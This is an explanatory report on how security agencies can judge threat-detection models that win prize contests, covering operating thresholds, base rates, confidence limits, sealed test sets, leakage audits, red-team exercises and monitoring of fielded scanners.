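A winning score usually does not answer the agency's question. An agency needs to know how many threats a model will catch, and how many harmless people it will stop, at the threshold the agency will use. Most contests rank models by an average over all the test cases, and some of these averages do not depend on any threshold. Even if every model scored the same on field data as in the contest, another entry could do better than the winner at the agency's threshold.

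### Three common scores

Contests often rank models by accuracy, log loss or AUC. Accuracy is usually calculated by treating any output above 0.5 as a threat. Log loss, which determined the winners of the Deepfake Detection Challenge, penalizes confident mistakes, so a lower score is better. AUC is the share of threat–harmless pairs in which the model gives the threat the higher output.

Suppose two models score the same 15 scans, five with a weapon and ten without. The agency can accept a false alarm on at most one harmless scan in ten, and it sets the operating threshold at 0.8.

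| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for the five weapons | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.05 |
| Outputs for the ten harmless scans | 0.85, 0.75, eight at 0.1 | three at 0.6, seven at 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 73% |
| Log loss | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| AUC | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Detection rate at 0.8 | 20% | 80% |
| False alarm rate at 0.8 | 10% | 0% |

Model A has the better accuracy, log loss and AUC, but at the operating threshold it finds one weapon and model B finds four. Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because model A gives the other four weapons outputs of 0.7, and any threshold low enough to catch them would also flag two harmless scans, twice as many as the agency can accept.

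Model B's log loss is worse mainly because it gave one weapon only a 5% chance. That mistake adds −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, to the total, as much as 28 correct answers at 90% confidence. Its AUC is worse because the same weapon ranks below all ten harmless scans. This is a real fault, but it makes the agency miss only one weapon. Model A's two high outputs for harmless scans make the agency miss four, though they account for only 8 of the 50 weapon–harmless pairs that make up the AUC. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* makes the general objection that AUC rates many hypothetical classifiers, one for each threshold, while a user needs one fixed rule.

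When threats are rare, a useless model can have a low log loss, just as it can have high accuracy. If one bag in a thousand holds a weapon, a model that outputs 0.001 for every bag has a log loss of only 0.008, even though it detects no weapons. Its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance, because it gives every bag the same score.

DHS launched its body-scanner contest partly to reduce the false alarms that require manual checks, as GCN (2017) reported. But the agency ranked the entries by log loss, which does not measure the false alarm rate at any threshold.

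### One threat in a million travellers

TSA (2025) reported screening 904 million passengers in 2024, or about 2.5 million a day. In a hypothetical case with invented rates, one passenger in a million carries a real threat, and every passenger goes through a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. On an average day, the detector would flag about 2.4 of the 2.5 passengers carrying a threat, along with 1% of everyone else, which is about 25,000 people.

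In general, if *t* is the share of travellers who carry a threat, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *dt* / (*dt* + *f*(1 − *t*))

Here, about one alarm in 10,500 is correct. On a test set where half the cases are threats, the same detector with the same two rates would be right in 99% of its alarms. An agency that saw only the 99% figure would greatly overestimate how many of the alarms its officers face will be real.

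According to GAO, a body scanner alarm can lead to a targeted pat-down and sometimes a test for traces of explosives. If each alarm took an officer two minutes, 25,000 alarms a day would take about 830 hours, or 104 eight-hour shifts nationwide. That workload is bearable, at roughly 350 hours of searching for each real threat found. Newsroom America's *TSA Screens Record 17.8 Million Thanksgiving Travelers* (2026) reports that TSA screened more than 3 million people on the Sunday after Thanksgiving in 2026. The detector would have raised about 5,000 more alarms that day.

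The same detector would be useless if officers had to clear the terminal after every alarm. Whether a low share of real alarms rules a model out therefore depends on how much time and disruption each check involves. Reducing false alarms still helps a great deal. In Defense Daily's *New Algorithm To Lower False Alarms In Body Scanners Is Effective*, a TSA official credits new scanner software with halving the false alarm rate. In the example, halving the rate would spare 12,500 people a search every day, though only one alarm in about 5,300 would be real.

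The agency could instead lower the threshold to catch more threats. If the detector's outputs for threats and for harmless travellers follow bell curves of equal width, raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would raise the false alarm rate from 1% to 5%. The detector would find one more threat every ten days, and officers would search an extra 100,000 people every day. Each additional threat found would require a million extra searches, compared with an average of 10,500 searches per threat found at the original threshold.

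The agency has to weigh security, privacy and money when deciding whether to accept that trade. Neither the entrants nor the contest organiser can make that decision for it, even if the organiser chooses a standard metric.

### The Inclusion 2024 deepfake challenge

A 2024 contest run by Ant Group and partner institutions shows that a model can have a high AUC and still be far from useful as a detector. *Inclusion 2024 · Global Multimedia Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the contest attracted 1,500 teams in two tracks, one for face images and one for video with sound. The test scores that counted towards the ranking were AUCs. The organisers also calculated detection rates at low false alarm rates, but only as supporting information.

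The winner of the image track reached an AUC of 0.98 on the public test set. The organisers nevertheless describe both detection problems as unresolved, and their figures for the video track show why. These are the detection rates of its three prizewinners on kinds of forgery that were absent from the training data:

| Team | At 10% false alarms | At 5% | At 2% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chuxiliyixiaosa (1st) | 53.4% | 37.5% | 22.9% | 15.5% |
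| ShuKing (2nd) | 41.3% | 34.3% | 27.2% | 22.8% |
| The Illusion Hunters (3rd) | 16.0% | 6.9% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

The winner leads at a false alarm rate of 10%, but at 1% the runner-up catches about 50% more fakes than the winner. The third team's detector is only slightly better than flagging videos at random.

Zhang and colleagues write that a service with many users needs a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 or even one in 10,000, well below any in the table. They conclude that detection at such rates is not yet good enough to use. The figures cover only unfamiliar forgeries, the hardest part of the test, but an agency would encounter those too.

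### How many threats a test needs

Harmless cases are easy to collect, so the number of threats usually limits a test. Suppose a model misses none of *n* threats. If its true miss rate were *m*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *m* gives about 3/*n*, the highest miss rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence.

If a detector misses nothing in 300 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is at most about 1%. Showing that the rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, again without a miss. These limits come from the "rule of three", which divides three by the number of trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. The trials must also be new, because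 if the same 300 trials helped to pick the winner, part of its perfect record may be luck.

Good models often fail a test that allows no misses. To show that a detection rate is at least 95%, an agency could require zero misses in 60 trials, but a model with a true detection rate of 98% would pass only 30% of the time. Allowing up to eight misses in 300 trials gives the same assurance, and the 98% model would pass about 85% of the time, but this takes five times as many trials.

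These numbers apply separately to each type of threat that needs its own guarantee. If 270 of 300 trials use handguns and 30 use ceramic knives, a perfect score shows only that the miss rate for knives is below about 10%. Testing ten types against a 1% limit each would take 3,000 trials. If the agency wants 95% confidence that all ten limits hold at once, it needs about 530 trials of each type, or 5,300 in total.

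### Repeated readings of the same person

All of these calculations assume independent readings. The DHS contest divided the body into 17 zones, and entrants predicted whether each zone contained a threat. Scanning 1,000 people once each gives 17,000 readings, but they are not all independent. A loose jacket or an unusual posture may confuse a model in several zones at once, so the readings from one person tend to be right or wrong together.

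The formula applied earlier to brain recordings from seven people also works here. With 17 zones and an assumed correlation, ρ, of 0.2, it divides the number of readings by 1 + 16 × 0.2 = 4.2, so the 17,000 readings are equivalent to about 4,050 independent ones. Adding zones or repeat scans would not help much, because each person can never count for more than 1/ρ independent readings, which is five in this example. To get beyond a total of 5,000, the organiser would need to scan more people.

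The same adjustment weakens the evidence from a perfect detection record. Suppose 30 volunteers each carry a weapon through the scanner ten times and the model misses none of the 300. At a correlation of 0.2, the trials are equivalent to about 107 independent ones, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 1% to roughly 2.8%. The true correlation could be higher, especially if each volunteer carries the same weapon in the same place every time, so the organiser should estimate it from the results.

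### What a model's probabilities mean

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 90% of the cases it rates as 90% likely to be threats are threats. Log loss has the advantage of reflecting calibration, which AUC does not measure because it depends only on the order of the outputs. DrivenData's *Problem description* for a contest on children's reading exercises tells entrants that calibrating a model can often improve its log loss.

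Calibration for one mix of cases does not carry over to another. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on a test set where half the cases are threats. An output of 99% then means the evidence is 99 times as likely to come from a threat as from a harmless case. At a checkpoint with one threat per million travellers, the same output means the traveller has about a one in 10,000 chance of being a threat. An officer who took "99%" literally would be wrong almost every time. The organiser can correct the output if it knows roughly how common threats are.

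ASVspoof 5, a 2024 contest on detecting faked speech, had a more basic calibration problem. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, explain that it assumed 5% of recordings would be fake, and that accepting a fake would cost ten times as much as rejecting a genuine recording. These assumptions lead to a simple score in which lower is better:

cost = share of fakes missed + 1.9 × share of genuine recordings flagged

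The main ranking used each model's lowest cost at any threshold, which the organisers found using the correct answers. In the division that allowed outside training data, the winner's cost was 0.075. The organisers also calculated the cost at the threshold that follows from their assumptions. At that threshold, the winner's cost was 1.0 because it accepted every recording as genuine. Fourteen of the division's 34 entries had the same cost, which is what an agency would get with no detector. The third-placed entry did best at that threshold, with a cost of 0.14.

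The winner failed partly because its outputs were on a different scale from the organisers' threshold. The outputs ran from 0 to 1, while the threshold, derived from the contest's assumptions, was about −0.64, so every output was above it. The organisers had encouraged entrants to use the threshold's scale but had not required it. A user could convert the outputs without changing their order, so the winner may still have been the best detector. But anyone who installed it with that threshold and did not convert the outputs would have caught nothing.

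Recalibration helps, but it is not always enough. *WeDefense* (2026) recalibrated a fake-speech detector using ASVspoof 5's development data. The detector's weighted error score at the fixed threshold fell from 0.121 to 0.047 on those data, and from 0.417 to 0.224 on the evaluation data, which contain other kinds of forgery. *WeDefense* warns that calibration often fails when the test data differ from the training data.

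### The people who answer the alarms

A contest scores only the model, but at a checkpoint an officer still has to find what the model has flagged. If the model flags 95% of weapons and officers find 90% of those, the checkpoint catches 85.5%.

Long runs of false alarms may lower the officers' share. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people who search images overlook rare targets disproportionately often. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) warns of alarm fatigue, in which staff start to ignore warnings, including real ones. In the checkpoint example, an officer who handled 20 alarms a shift would meet a real threat about once in 525 shifts, or more than two years of work. Two models with equal detection rates could therefore give different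 results in use if one raises many more false alarms.

### Can a contest score the right quantity?

Defenders of prize competitions can reply that the format is not to blame for this, because an agency that wants a certain detection rate at a certain false alarm rate can rank the entries on exactly that. ASVspoof 5 moved in this direction by weighting each kind of error, and the RARE25 challenge, which Jaspers and colleagues ran in 2025, went further.

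RARE25 entrants had to find early signs of cancer in images of the gullet. For the final ranking, the organisers set each model's threshold so that it detected 90% of the cancers, then measured what share of its alarms were real. They resampled the test images to include 100 harmless ones for every cancer, close to the ratio doctors see in routine checks. An organiser can also calculate this share without a realistic mix of test cases, by measuring separately how often a model misses real cases and how often it flags harmless ones, then adjusting for the expected mix.

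Entrants tuned their models to the measure. The winning team, from the German Cancer Research Center, trained half of the 40 models it combined to improve the share of alarms that were real at 90% detection. Another team used the same measure to decide when to stop training. An agency that ranks entries by AUC or log loss gives entrants little reason to do this.

The measure also made the models look much worse than AUC did. The winner's AUC was 0.92, but only 3.5% of its alarms were real, and every other team did worse. On the full test set, which had only about seven harmless images per cancer, 32% of the same model's alarms were real. Both figures imply that it flagged roughly a quarter of the harmless images. The 3.5% figure would be far more useful than the AUC to a hospital considering the model.

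The reply is right that a contest can rank models on a suitable quantity, but the agency has to specify that quantity precisely. If it asks only for "good detection at low false alarm rates", the winner can depend on which rates are counted. One common measure, the partial AUC, averages the detection rate over a range of low false alarm rates. *Exploring Self-Supervised Audio Models for Generalized Anomalous Sound Detection* (2025), on detecting faulty machines by their noise, uses false alarm rates from 0 to 10%. With straight lines drawn between the published Inclusion 2024 figures, that range would leave the same team first in the video track, with an average detection rate of 35% against 32%. Cutting the range to 5% would put the runner-up ahead, by 26% to 24%.

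Scores at a strict threshold are also less precise than AUC. If a model's false alarm rate is 0.1%, a test with 10,000 harmless cases will produce only about ten false alarms, and the true rate could easily be half or almost double the measured one. RARE25's winner came first in only 60% of the organisers' resampled test sets. An organiser who ranks entries this way therefore needs a larger test set, or must accept that the top few entries are practically tied.

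The main rankings in ASVspoof 5 and RARE25 did not test whether entrants could choose a threshold in advance, because the organisers set it using the correct answers to the test data. An agency does not have those answers when it deploys a detector. It could require each entrant to submit a threshold with the model, and score both error rates at that threshold. A team that had not calibrated its model would then lose points, and the agency would learn of the problem before deployment.

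TSA classifies the detection rates it requires for airport screening, so it can't publish them as a competition's target. It could instead publish a stand-in requirement, keep every model's output for every test case, and privately recalculate the results using the real requirement. The best entry under the stand-in might not be the best under the real requirement, but the agency would know how each finalist measured up against it. TSA could also award the top prize only if an entry met the published rates, so that it would not have to declare a winner when no entry was good enough.

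## Which tests should a winning model pass before an agency accepts it?

Before accepting a winning model, an agency should rebuild it from source code, check the data for leaks, and score it once on test data that no developer has ever seen. It should then test the model on unfamiliar equipment and threats, and pay people to try to defeat it. The easier checks come first so that a flawed model doesn't use up secret test data.

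Suppose, as before, that an agency requires a detector to find at least 95% of weapons and raise false alarms on at most 5% of harmless cases.

### Freeze the model and rebuild it

The winning team hands over its program, its operating threshold, its training code and data, and any ready-made model it started from. The agency computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The agency can later use these hashes to prove that it tested the model it received.

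Next, the agency retrains the model from the source code. Chance affects training, so the agency should do this several times, say five, and compare the retrained versions with the submitted model on the contest's private data. The submitted model passes if its detection and false alarm rates are close to theirs. If it does much better than all of them, the team may have used undeclared data. A small lead is weak evidence of this, because a model trained only on declared data has a one in six chance of outscoring all five retrained versions, and a higher chance if the team submitted the best of many runs.

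A retrained version is also the safer choice, because the agency knows what went into it. But retraining would copy any answers hidden in the code, like those in the PetFinder.my contest, so the agency still has to test the model on new cases.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does part of this for face recognition software. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, explain that NIST first checks that the software gives the same outputs on its own computers as on the developer's. NIST does not let the software adapt to the test images, because customers almost always use such software as shipped. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), developers send compiled programs, so NIST cannot retrain them. An agency awarding a prize can require winners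 to submit their source code.

### Check the data for leaks

Auditors need the contest data, the winner's own training data and the secret test set. They look for duplicates and for people or bags that appear in more than one of these datasets, and check whether a simple classifier can guess the answers from irrelevant details.

Paired scans test whether the model is responding to the weapon. Staff scan the same bag twice on the same machine, once with a weapon and once without. If the model flags 95% of the bags with a weapon and 90% of the same bags without one, it is mostly reacting to something else, such as the machine.

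The model passes the audit if no case appears on both sides, no simple classifier exceeds a limit set beforehand, and the model's false alarm rate on the unarmed bags stays within the requirement. If the fault lies in the agency's own data, the agency should repair them before testing anything else on them.

### Score it once on a sealed test set

The central test uses a sealed test set held by an independent body. In October 2026, Anthony Cioppa and colleagues proposed in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* that agencies use such tests when buying AI systems. They call the test cases "golden samples", an industrial term. Only the independent evaluator holds these samples, which are used solely to measure performance. Neither the samples nor details that would let someone reconstruct them are ever published.

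NIST's face recognition tests come close to this. Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) quotes NIST's Patrick Grother calling tests on unseen images "the gold standard" because they leave fewer opportunities to cheat. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, last updated in 2025) says developers in the main tracks may submit once every four months. Grother and colleagues say this limit slows tuning to the test data and saves computing power. A developer whose software tries to contact a server loses all its tests and published reports.

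NIST also bars anonymous entries and publishes every result under the developer's name, which discourages developers from testing many versions and revealing only the best. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites research that found companies tested up to 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, before releasing one.

The Transportation Security Laboratory, which tests screening equipment for TSA, similarly limits developers' involvement. A manufacturer delivers its machine, sets it up and trains the operators, then takes no part in the test (Baum, 2012). Hallowell, the laboratory's director, told Congress in *Statement for the Record* (2008) that an independent observer attends certification tests. The result is a pass or a fail. Krenzien, in *Transportation Security Laboratory Overview*, explains that the agency then receives a detailed briefing and the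 developer a minimal one. Developers get detailed feedback only from separate readiness tests beforehand.

Such tests catch exaggerated claims. According to AFCEA, an association for defence and security technology, the laboratory's director said that a company may claim its product detects certain explosives and the laboratory may then find otherwise.

An outside observer would matter even more if the laboratory tested winners of the body-scanner contest, because its own directorate ran that contest. An independent tester could instead run the contest, as NIST did in the 2017 Face Recognition Prize Challenge with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

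The model should take this test only once. Suppose a model that falls just short of the requirement has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If its developer can submit ten slightly different versions, each tested on new data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To allow ten attempts and keep the overall risk near 5%, the agency would have to make each test strict enough that such a model has only a 0.5% chance of passing.

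### Test new sites, machines, periods and threats

A sealed test set can still resemble the contest data too closely. Part of it should therefore come from airports, scanner models and months the contest did not cover, and the agency should score each group separately. This can expose a model that works only under the contest's conditions.

TSA regulates roughly 440 airports. If a model meets the requirement at five airports chosen at random, the agency can be 95% confident only that it would fail at no more than about 45% of them. If it meets the requirement at 20 randomly chosen airports, that limit falls to about 14%. Thousands of extra scans from the same five airports would not lower the limit, because they would provide no data on the others.

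The sealed set should also include threat types that no entrant has trained on. According to GAO, in 2016 TSA ranked more than 300 explosive materials that attackers were most likely to use. No contest is likely to cover them all. If the model misses an unfamiliar material, the agency can reject the model, or accept it for other threats and keep a different check for that material.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers tests of software that marks possible tumours and other abnormalities in medical scans. It allows developers to add cases that doctors find difficult, but advises against choosing cases by how the software performed on them. A security agency comparing finalists should follow the same rule. If it filled the test with weapons that one finalist had missed, that finalist would look worse than its rivals even if all were equally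 good.

### Require the confidence limit to pass

The measured detection rate could be above 95% by luck. The agency should require the lower 95% confidence limit, the lowest true rate reasonably consistent with the result, to be at least 95%. For the false alarm rate, it should require the upper limit to be no higher than 5%.

| Weapons in the test | Weapons found | Measured rate | Lower limit | Result |
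|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 291 | 97% | 94.8% | Fail |
| 600 | 582 | 97% | 95.6% | Pass |

Both models have the same measured rate, but only the larger test gives enough evidence to accept its model. The smaller test doesn't show that its model is bad. If an agency keeps rejecting good models, it should add more threats to its test instead of lowering the requirement. Repeated scans of one volunteer provide less evidence than the same number of scans of different volunteers.

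The agency must write down the requirement, the operating threshold and the scoring rules before anyone runs the model. Otherwise it could move the threshold until the model passed, and the confidence limit would no longer be valid. The FDA likewise advises developers to set the scoring process before the evaluation begins.

### Report each group of people separately

A model can have an acceptable average and still perform badly for a small group. Suppose 2% of travellers wear religious headwear and the detector raises false alarms on 20% of them, compared with 4.5% of everyone else. The overall false-alarm rate is 4.8%, which meets the requirement. GAO reports that TSA's body scanners can lead to extra screening more often for people wearing religious headwear than for others.

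NIST reports error rates by population group, and in 2019 it published a study of how these rates differed between groups for nearly 200 face recognition algorithms. In medical imaging, the FDA wants enough cases from each important group to calculate a confidence interval. It asks for enough to prove that the software works in every group only if the developer claims that it does.

A security agency should set stricter requirements for groups defined by a feature that attackers can adopt. If a detector misses more weapons under loose clothing, smugglers will wear loose clothing, so the detection rate for people in loose clothing has to meet the full requirement. For other groups, the agency can set a maximum false alarm rate in advance and collect more data where the estimate is too uncertain to judge.

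### Attack the model

A fixed test set does not adapt to the detector as an attacker would, so the last test is a red-team exercise. The testers should first try to evade the detector as outsiders, then with a copy of the model, in case a real attacker obtains one. Before they start, the agency decides how many testers will take part, how long they will have, and what detection rate the model must keep against their best method.

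When a red team tries hundreds of tricks, some will succeed by luck, so the agency should repeat each promising trick in new trials before counting it as a weakness. The red team should also try to cause false alarms. If it finds nothing in four weeks, the model may still have weaknesses that other testers or more time might reveal.

In its readiness tests, the Transportation Security Laboratory already hides explosives in increasingly difficult ways while the manufacturer improves the machine. Hallowell says this can take several months to a year. Because the manufacturer tunes its machine to those hiding places, the final red team needs different ones. Any repair after the red-team exercise produces a new model, which the agency must freeze and retest on new sealed cases. The laboratory sometimes requires a machine to repeat certification after a change that may affect its performance.

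The exercise should include the officers who will use the detector, because testing the software alone does not show how they will act on its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to mistaken face recognition matches, as of March 2026.

### Buying with golden samples

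Cioppa and colleagues compare a scientific contest with two ways for an agency to choose a supplier:

| | Scientific contest | Purchase with golden samples | Purchase without golden samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers see the test images | Yes, without answers | Never | Yes, at least in part |
| Developers see the answers | After the deadline | Never | Before or during the evaluation |
| Risk of deliberate gaming | Medium | Very low | High |
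| Outsiders can reproduce the results | Easily, after the contest | Hardly | To some extent |
| Trust in the scores | High during the contest | Highest | Low to medium |

They rate purchasing without golden samples as the most dangerous option, and say that most companies now buy AI this way, relying on published benchmarks or the supplier's own figures. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they fit the evidence on leaked test questions. An agency that fielded a contest winner on its private score alone would do better than those companies, but it would still be using the same data to choose the model and to judge it.

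The paper also recommends a "sealed exam" for scientific contests, an idea it takes from Cruz and Aji. Developers submit frozen models before they know what kinds of task the exam contains, and the organiser runs every model with the same program. The organiser then publishes the tasks and the scoring code, after which the tasks can no longer serve as golden samples. Cruz and Aji have not yet run such an exam, and they warn that a small set of tasks might favour some models by chance.

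The test for a threat detector shouldn't be a complete surprise. Entrants need to know whether they are looking for guns in bags or viruses in DNA, but not which guns, bags or scanners the test will use.

### Can outsiders trust a secret test?

A serious objection to keeping the test secret is that outsiders cannot find mistakes in it. OpenAI found faults in well over half of the SWE-bench Verified problems it audited, which was possible only because it had the problems. If a sealed test set had wrong labels, a good detector might fail and nobody outside would know why.

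Several of Cruz and Aji's rules reduce this risk. The people who choose the test cases do not run the test or write the report. The organiser publishes a hash of the encrypted test set beforehand, so anyone can later confirm it did not change. If someone finds a scoring error, the organiser discloses it and scores every model again. A hash cannot show that the labels were right, so a second team should label the cases independently, and outside experts with security clearance should examine them.

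An agency can also disclose test results while keeping the data secret. NIST publishes error rates but not its images. Inspectors from outside TSA can see even its classified requirements.

Cioppa and colleagues suggest running a public and a sealed track side by side. After the public contest, researchers receive the data and answers, while the agency bases its decision on sealed cases. If a model does well on the public track but badly on the sealed one, it may have benefited from a leak or depend on the contest's conditions, or the sealed test may be faulty. Each possibility is worth investigating. The two tracks only partly answer the objection, because outsiders still cannot reproduce the result the agency relies on. For a weapons detector, that limitation is worth accepting, since a published test set would show smugglers what the machine had to find.

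### How much does each result leak?

Each reported result reveals something about the sealed data, but a pass or fail reveals much less than a score. Suppose a developer makes ten attempts on the same 4,000 cases and stops after a pass. If the tester reports only "pass" or "fail", all the developer learns from the sealed data before each new attempt is that the earlier models failed. The developer could therefore have planned all ten models in advance, so the union bound applies and gives a 95% margin of ±2.7 points across all ten.

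If the tester reports each score to a tenth of a point, each report can take about 1,000 values, and the tenth model can depend on any combination of the nine earlier scores. The same bound then guarantees only ±9.1 points. This is a worst case, and methods such as the Ladder and Thresholdout lie between these extremes, but it shows why it is sensible for the laboratory to tell developers little.

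The agency also has to replace old test cases. When developers reuse test data, the FDA recommends drawing the cases for each test at random from a growing database, retiring cases from outdated equipment, and allowing each case only a small, fixed number of uses. It also recommends that developers see only summary results and that a log record everyone who uses the data. This guidance is not binding, and the FDA still prefers new cases whenever the algorithm has changed.

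If each test draws 2,000 cases from a database of 10,000, a second test would repeat about 400 cases from the first. Doubling the database between tests would cut the overlap to about 200. The FDA also asks for separate results on the repeated and new cases. A model that does clearly better on the repeated cases may have become tuned to them.

NIST also renews its data. It paused its face tests in August 2025 to upgrade its computers and bring in new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. The tests were running again by March 2026, when Biometric Update reported that two more companies had joined.

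### Is the testing worth the cost and delay?

New threat data are expensive to collect. To show a miss rate of at most 1% for each of TSA's 300 or so explosive materials, an agency would need about 300 scans of each, or 90,000 in total, with no misses. In 2019 Sandia National Laboratories reported having around 300 labelled scans for each of just five materials, on machines from two manufacturers, and those were for developing detectors. A realistic test therefore has to group similar materials, so it could overlook a weakness in one of them.

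An agency can still use the cases it collects more than once. Cioppa and colleagues suggest moving older sealed cases into the next contest's hidden test, and later releasing them as training data. Cases reused this way no longer serve as golden samples, so the agency has to keep collecting new ones, but the money it spends on collection also pays for better models. For explosives, it could release only the cases that would not help an attacker.

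The agency also has to decide who pays for the tests. In 2008 Hallowell supported letting the laboratory charge companies for certification. A fee might suit a scanner manufacturer, but it could drive away the students and small teams that prizes are meant to attract, so the agency should pay to test its finalists.

Testing can also keep a useful detector out of service, but most of the two to seven years TSA takes to put a new standard into effect seems to be spent elsewhere. Hallowell says that certification itself may take only a few weeks. According to Baum, the stages before it took anywhere from ten days to more than two years, usually depending on how fast the manufacturer worked. Adding outside testers may not save time. TSA began allowing outside companies to do testing in 2013, but GAO found that manufacturers had used this option only five times and that TSA did not know whether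 it made the process faster.

Waiting does most harm when the existing equipment is poor. If current scanners find 80% of weapons and a new model's lower limit is 90%, rejecting the model because it misses the 95% requirement leaves travellers with the worse detector. The agency could set a second, lower pass mark in advance for limited use alongside existing checks. It should still run the sealed test, because otherwise it would not know whether the new model was better.

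### Failures and safeguards

| Failure | Safeguard | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The team trained on undeclared data | Retrain from source several times | Answers in the code or in a ready-made model |
| The model recognises the scanner or the person | Leakage audit and paired scans | Clues that nobody thought to check |
| The winner tuned to the leaderboard or was lucky | One run on a sealed test set | Faults shared by the contest data and the sealed data |
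| The model fails at other airports or on other machines | Separate scores for new sites, devices and periods | Conditions outside the sample |
| The model misses unfamiliar threats | Threat types withheld from the contest | Threats that the agency has not foreseen |
| A small test flatters the model | Confidence limits must meet a requirement fixed in advance | Related trials counted as independent |
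| The average hides a badly served group | Results for each group | Groups too small to measure |
| Attackers look for weak points | Red-team exercise with new methods | Attackers with more time or skill |
| Developers learn from repeated tests | Pass-or-fail results, few attempts, new cases | Slow leakage between replacements |
| The sealed test itself contains errors | Second labelling team and cleared outside reviewers | Mistakes that both teams make |

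## What should an agency check during a trial and after fielding?

Before a model affects any decisions, an agency should run it beside the existing system and count its alarms. Ordinary traffic shows how often the model would stop harmless people, but it contains too few real threats to show how many the model misses. To measure misses, the agency has to plant test threats during the trial and for as long as the model is in use. US rules on government AI require testing and monitoring, but they set no minimum detection rate and allow several exceptions.

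### A shadow trial

In a shadow trial, the new model analyzes the same scans as the existing system, and the agency records the model's answers without showing them to officers. A bad model therefore can't cause a missed weapon or a needless search during the trial.

Suppose five airports each run a shadow trial on 20,000 passengers. Officers don't search people whom only the new model flags, so nobody finds out whether those alarms were right. The agency can still estimate the false alarm rate by dividing alarms by passengers, because if one passenger in a million carries a threat, practically every alarm is false. A rate of 5% across all 100,000 passengers would have a standard error of 0.07 percentage points.

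The agency should look at each airport separately. If the alarm rate is 4% at four airports and 9% at the fifth, the average is 5%, but the fifth airport would need more than twice as many searches as each of the others. The trial also shows how long the model takes per scan and how often it crashes or returns no answer.

A very low false alarm rate can mean that a model is missing threats. In an airport trial, the hypothetical X-ray model that recognised the laboratory's scanner would raise no false alarms because it would not flag any bags.

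At a rate of one real threat per million passengers, a group of 100,000 would probably include none. To include about 300, the trial would have to cover 300 million passengers, which is about four months of all TSA's screening. Even then, the agency would learn only of the threats that the existing system or an officer caught.

A shadow trial also can't show how officers would respond to the new alarms. To learn that, the agency needs a small live trial in which an alarm from either system leads to a search. The new model can then add searches but can't clear anyone the old system flags.

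The agency should decide before the trial how much disruption it will accept. In 2016 TSA installed software aimed at a specific threat on a limited number of body scanners, tested its effect on operations, and stopped the rollout. GAO found no explanation in TSA's documents of how officials had weighed the security benefit against the disruption and cost.

### Planted test threats

A tester can carry a replica weapon through the checkpoint, which tests the scanner, the model and the officer together. The agency can also use threat image projection, in which software inserts the image of a threat into a scan of a real traveller's bag. This is easy enough to do every day, but it doesn't test the scanner, because a worn sensor that blurs real objects would leave the inserted one sharp.

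A model may also learn to recognise the insertion itself. *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a US paper for a regional ICAO meeting, reports that TSA is piloting synthetic images of bags to train detection software and wants to use synthetic data in certification tests. If the same image generator supplied both the training and the test images, a model could pass by recognising traces the generator leaves. The paper also reports that TSA and DHS are developing a strategy to check that algorithms respond to threats and not to irrelevant details. A simple check is to insert harmless objects, such as umbrellas, with the same insertion software. A model that flags many of them is probably reacting to the insertion.

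An agency can detect a serious decline in a detector's performance by planting a modest number of threats. Suppose the detector normally finds 97% of them. The agency plants 50 a month and investigates if the detector misses five or more in any month. Chance alone would trigger an investigation about once in five years. If the detection rate fell to 90%, the agency would have a 57% chance of catching the drop in the first month and a 92% chance within three months.

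Doing this at each of TSA's roughly 440 airports would take 22,000 tests a month, and about seven airports a month would trigger an investigation by chance. The agency could instead test at randomly chosen airports and pool the results by scanner model. This would detect a fault common to one model but might miss a single faulty scanner.

### What TSA did about its fielded machines

Equipment that passed its laboratory tests can later stop meeting the requirements. GAO's December 2019 report, GAO-20-56, found that TSA did not ensure that screening machines kept meeting detection requirements after installation. TSA relied on certification before purchase and regular calibration at airports. To calibrate a checked-baggage scanner, an officer runs a kit of items with known densities through it and confirms that they appear correctly on the screen. This confirms that the machine works at a basic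 level but does not measure what share of explosives it detects.

In 2015 and 2016, DHS took a sample of explosives trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners out of airports and tested them in the laboratory. Some no longer met the requirements for detection rate, false alarm rate, or both. One trace detector's detection rate was much lower than required. TSA officials blamed poor maintenance and said they had tightened maintenance controls, but TSA could not tell how well the controls worked without further tests. A frozen model's performance could also decline, because the machine that supplies its inputs wears out.

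TSA responded in 2020 with a policy for reviewing each type of equipment after installation. A December 2023 update set the interval at two to three years, which managers can change with approval. GAO accepted that TSA now had a process but still lists its recommendation to carry out that process as partially addressed. GAO found notable progress in the first reviews, especially for checked-baggage scanners. It was also concerned about whether TSA was collecting enough test data, and about the lack of specific plans for measuring detection by body scanners and by computed tomography machines, which build three-dimensional X-ray images.

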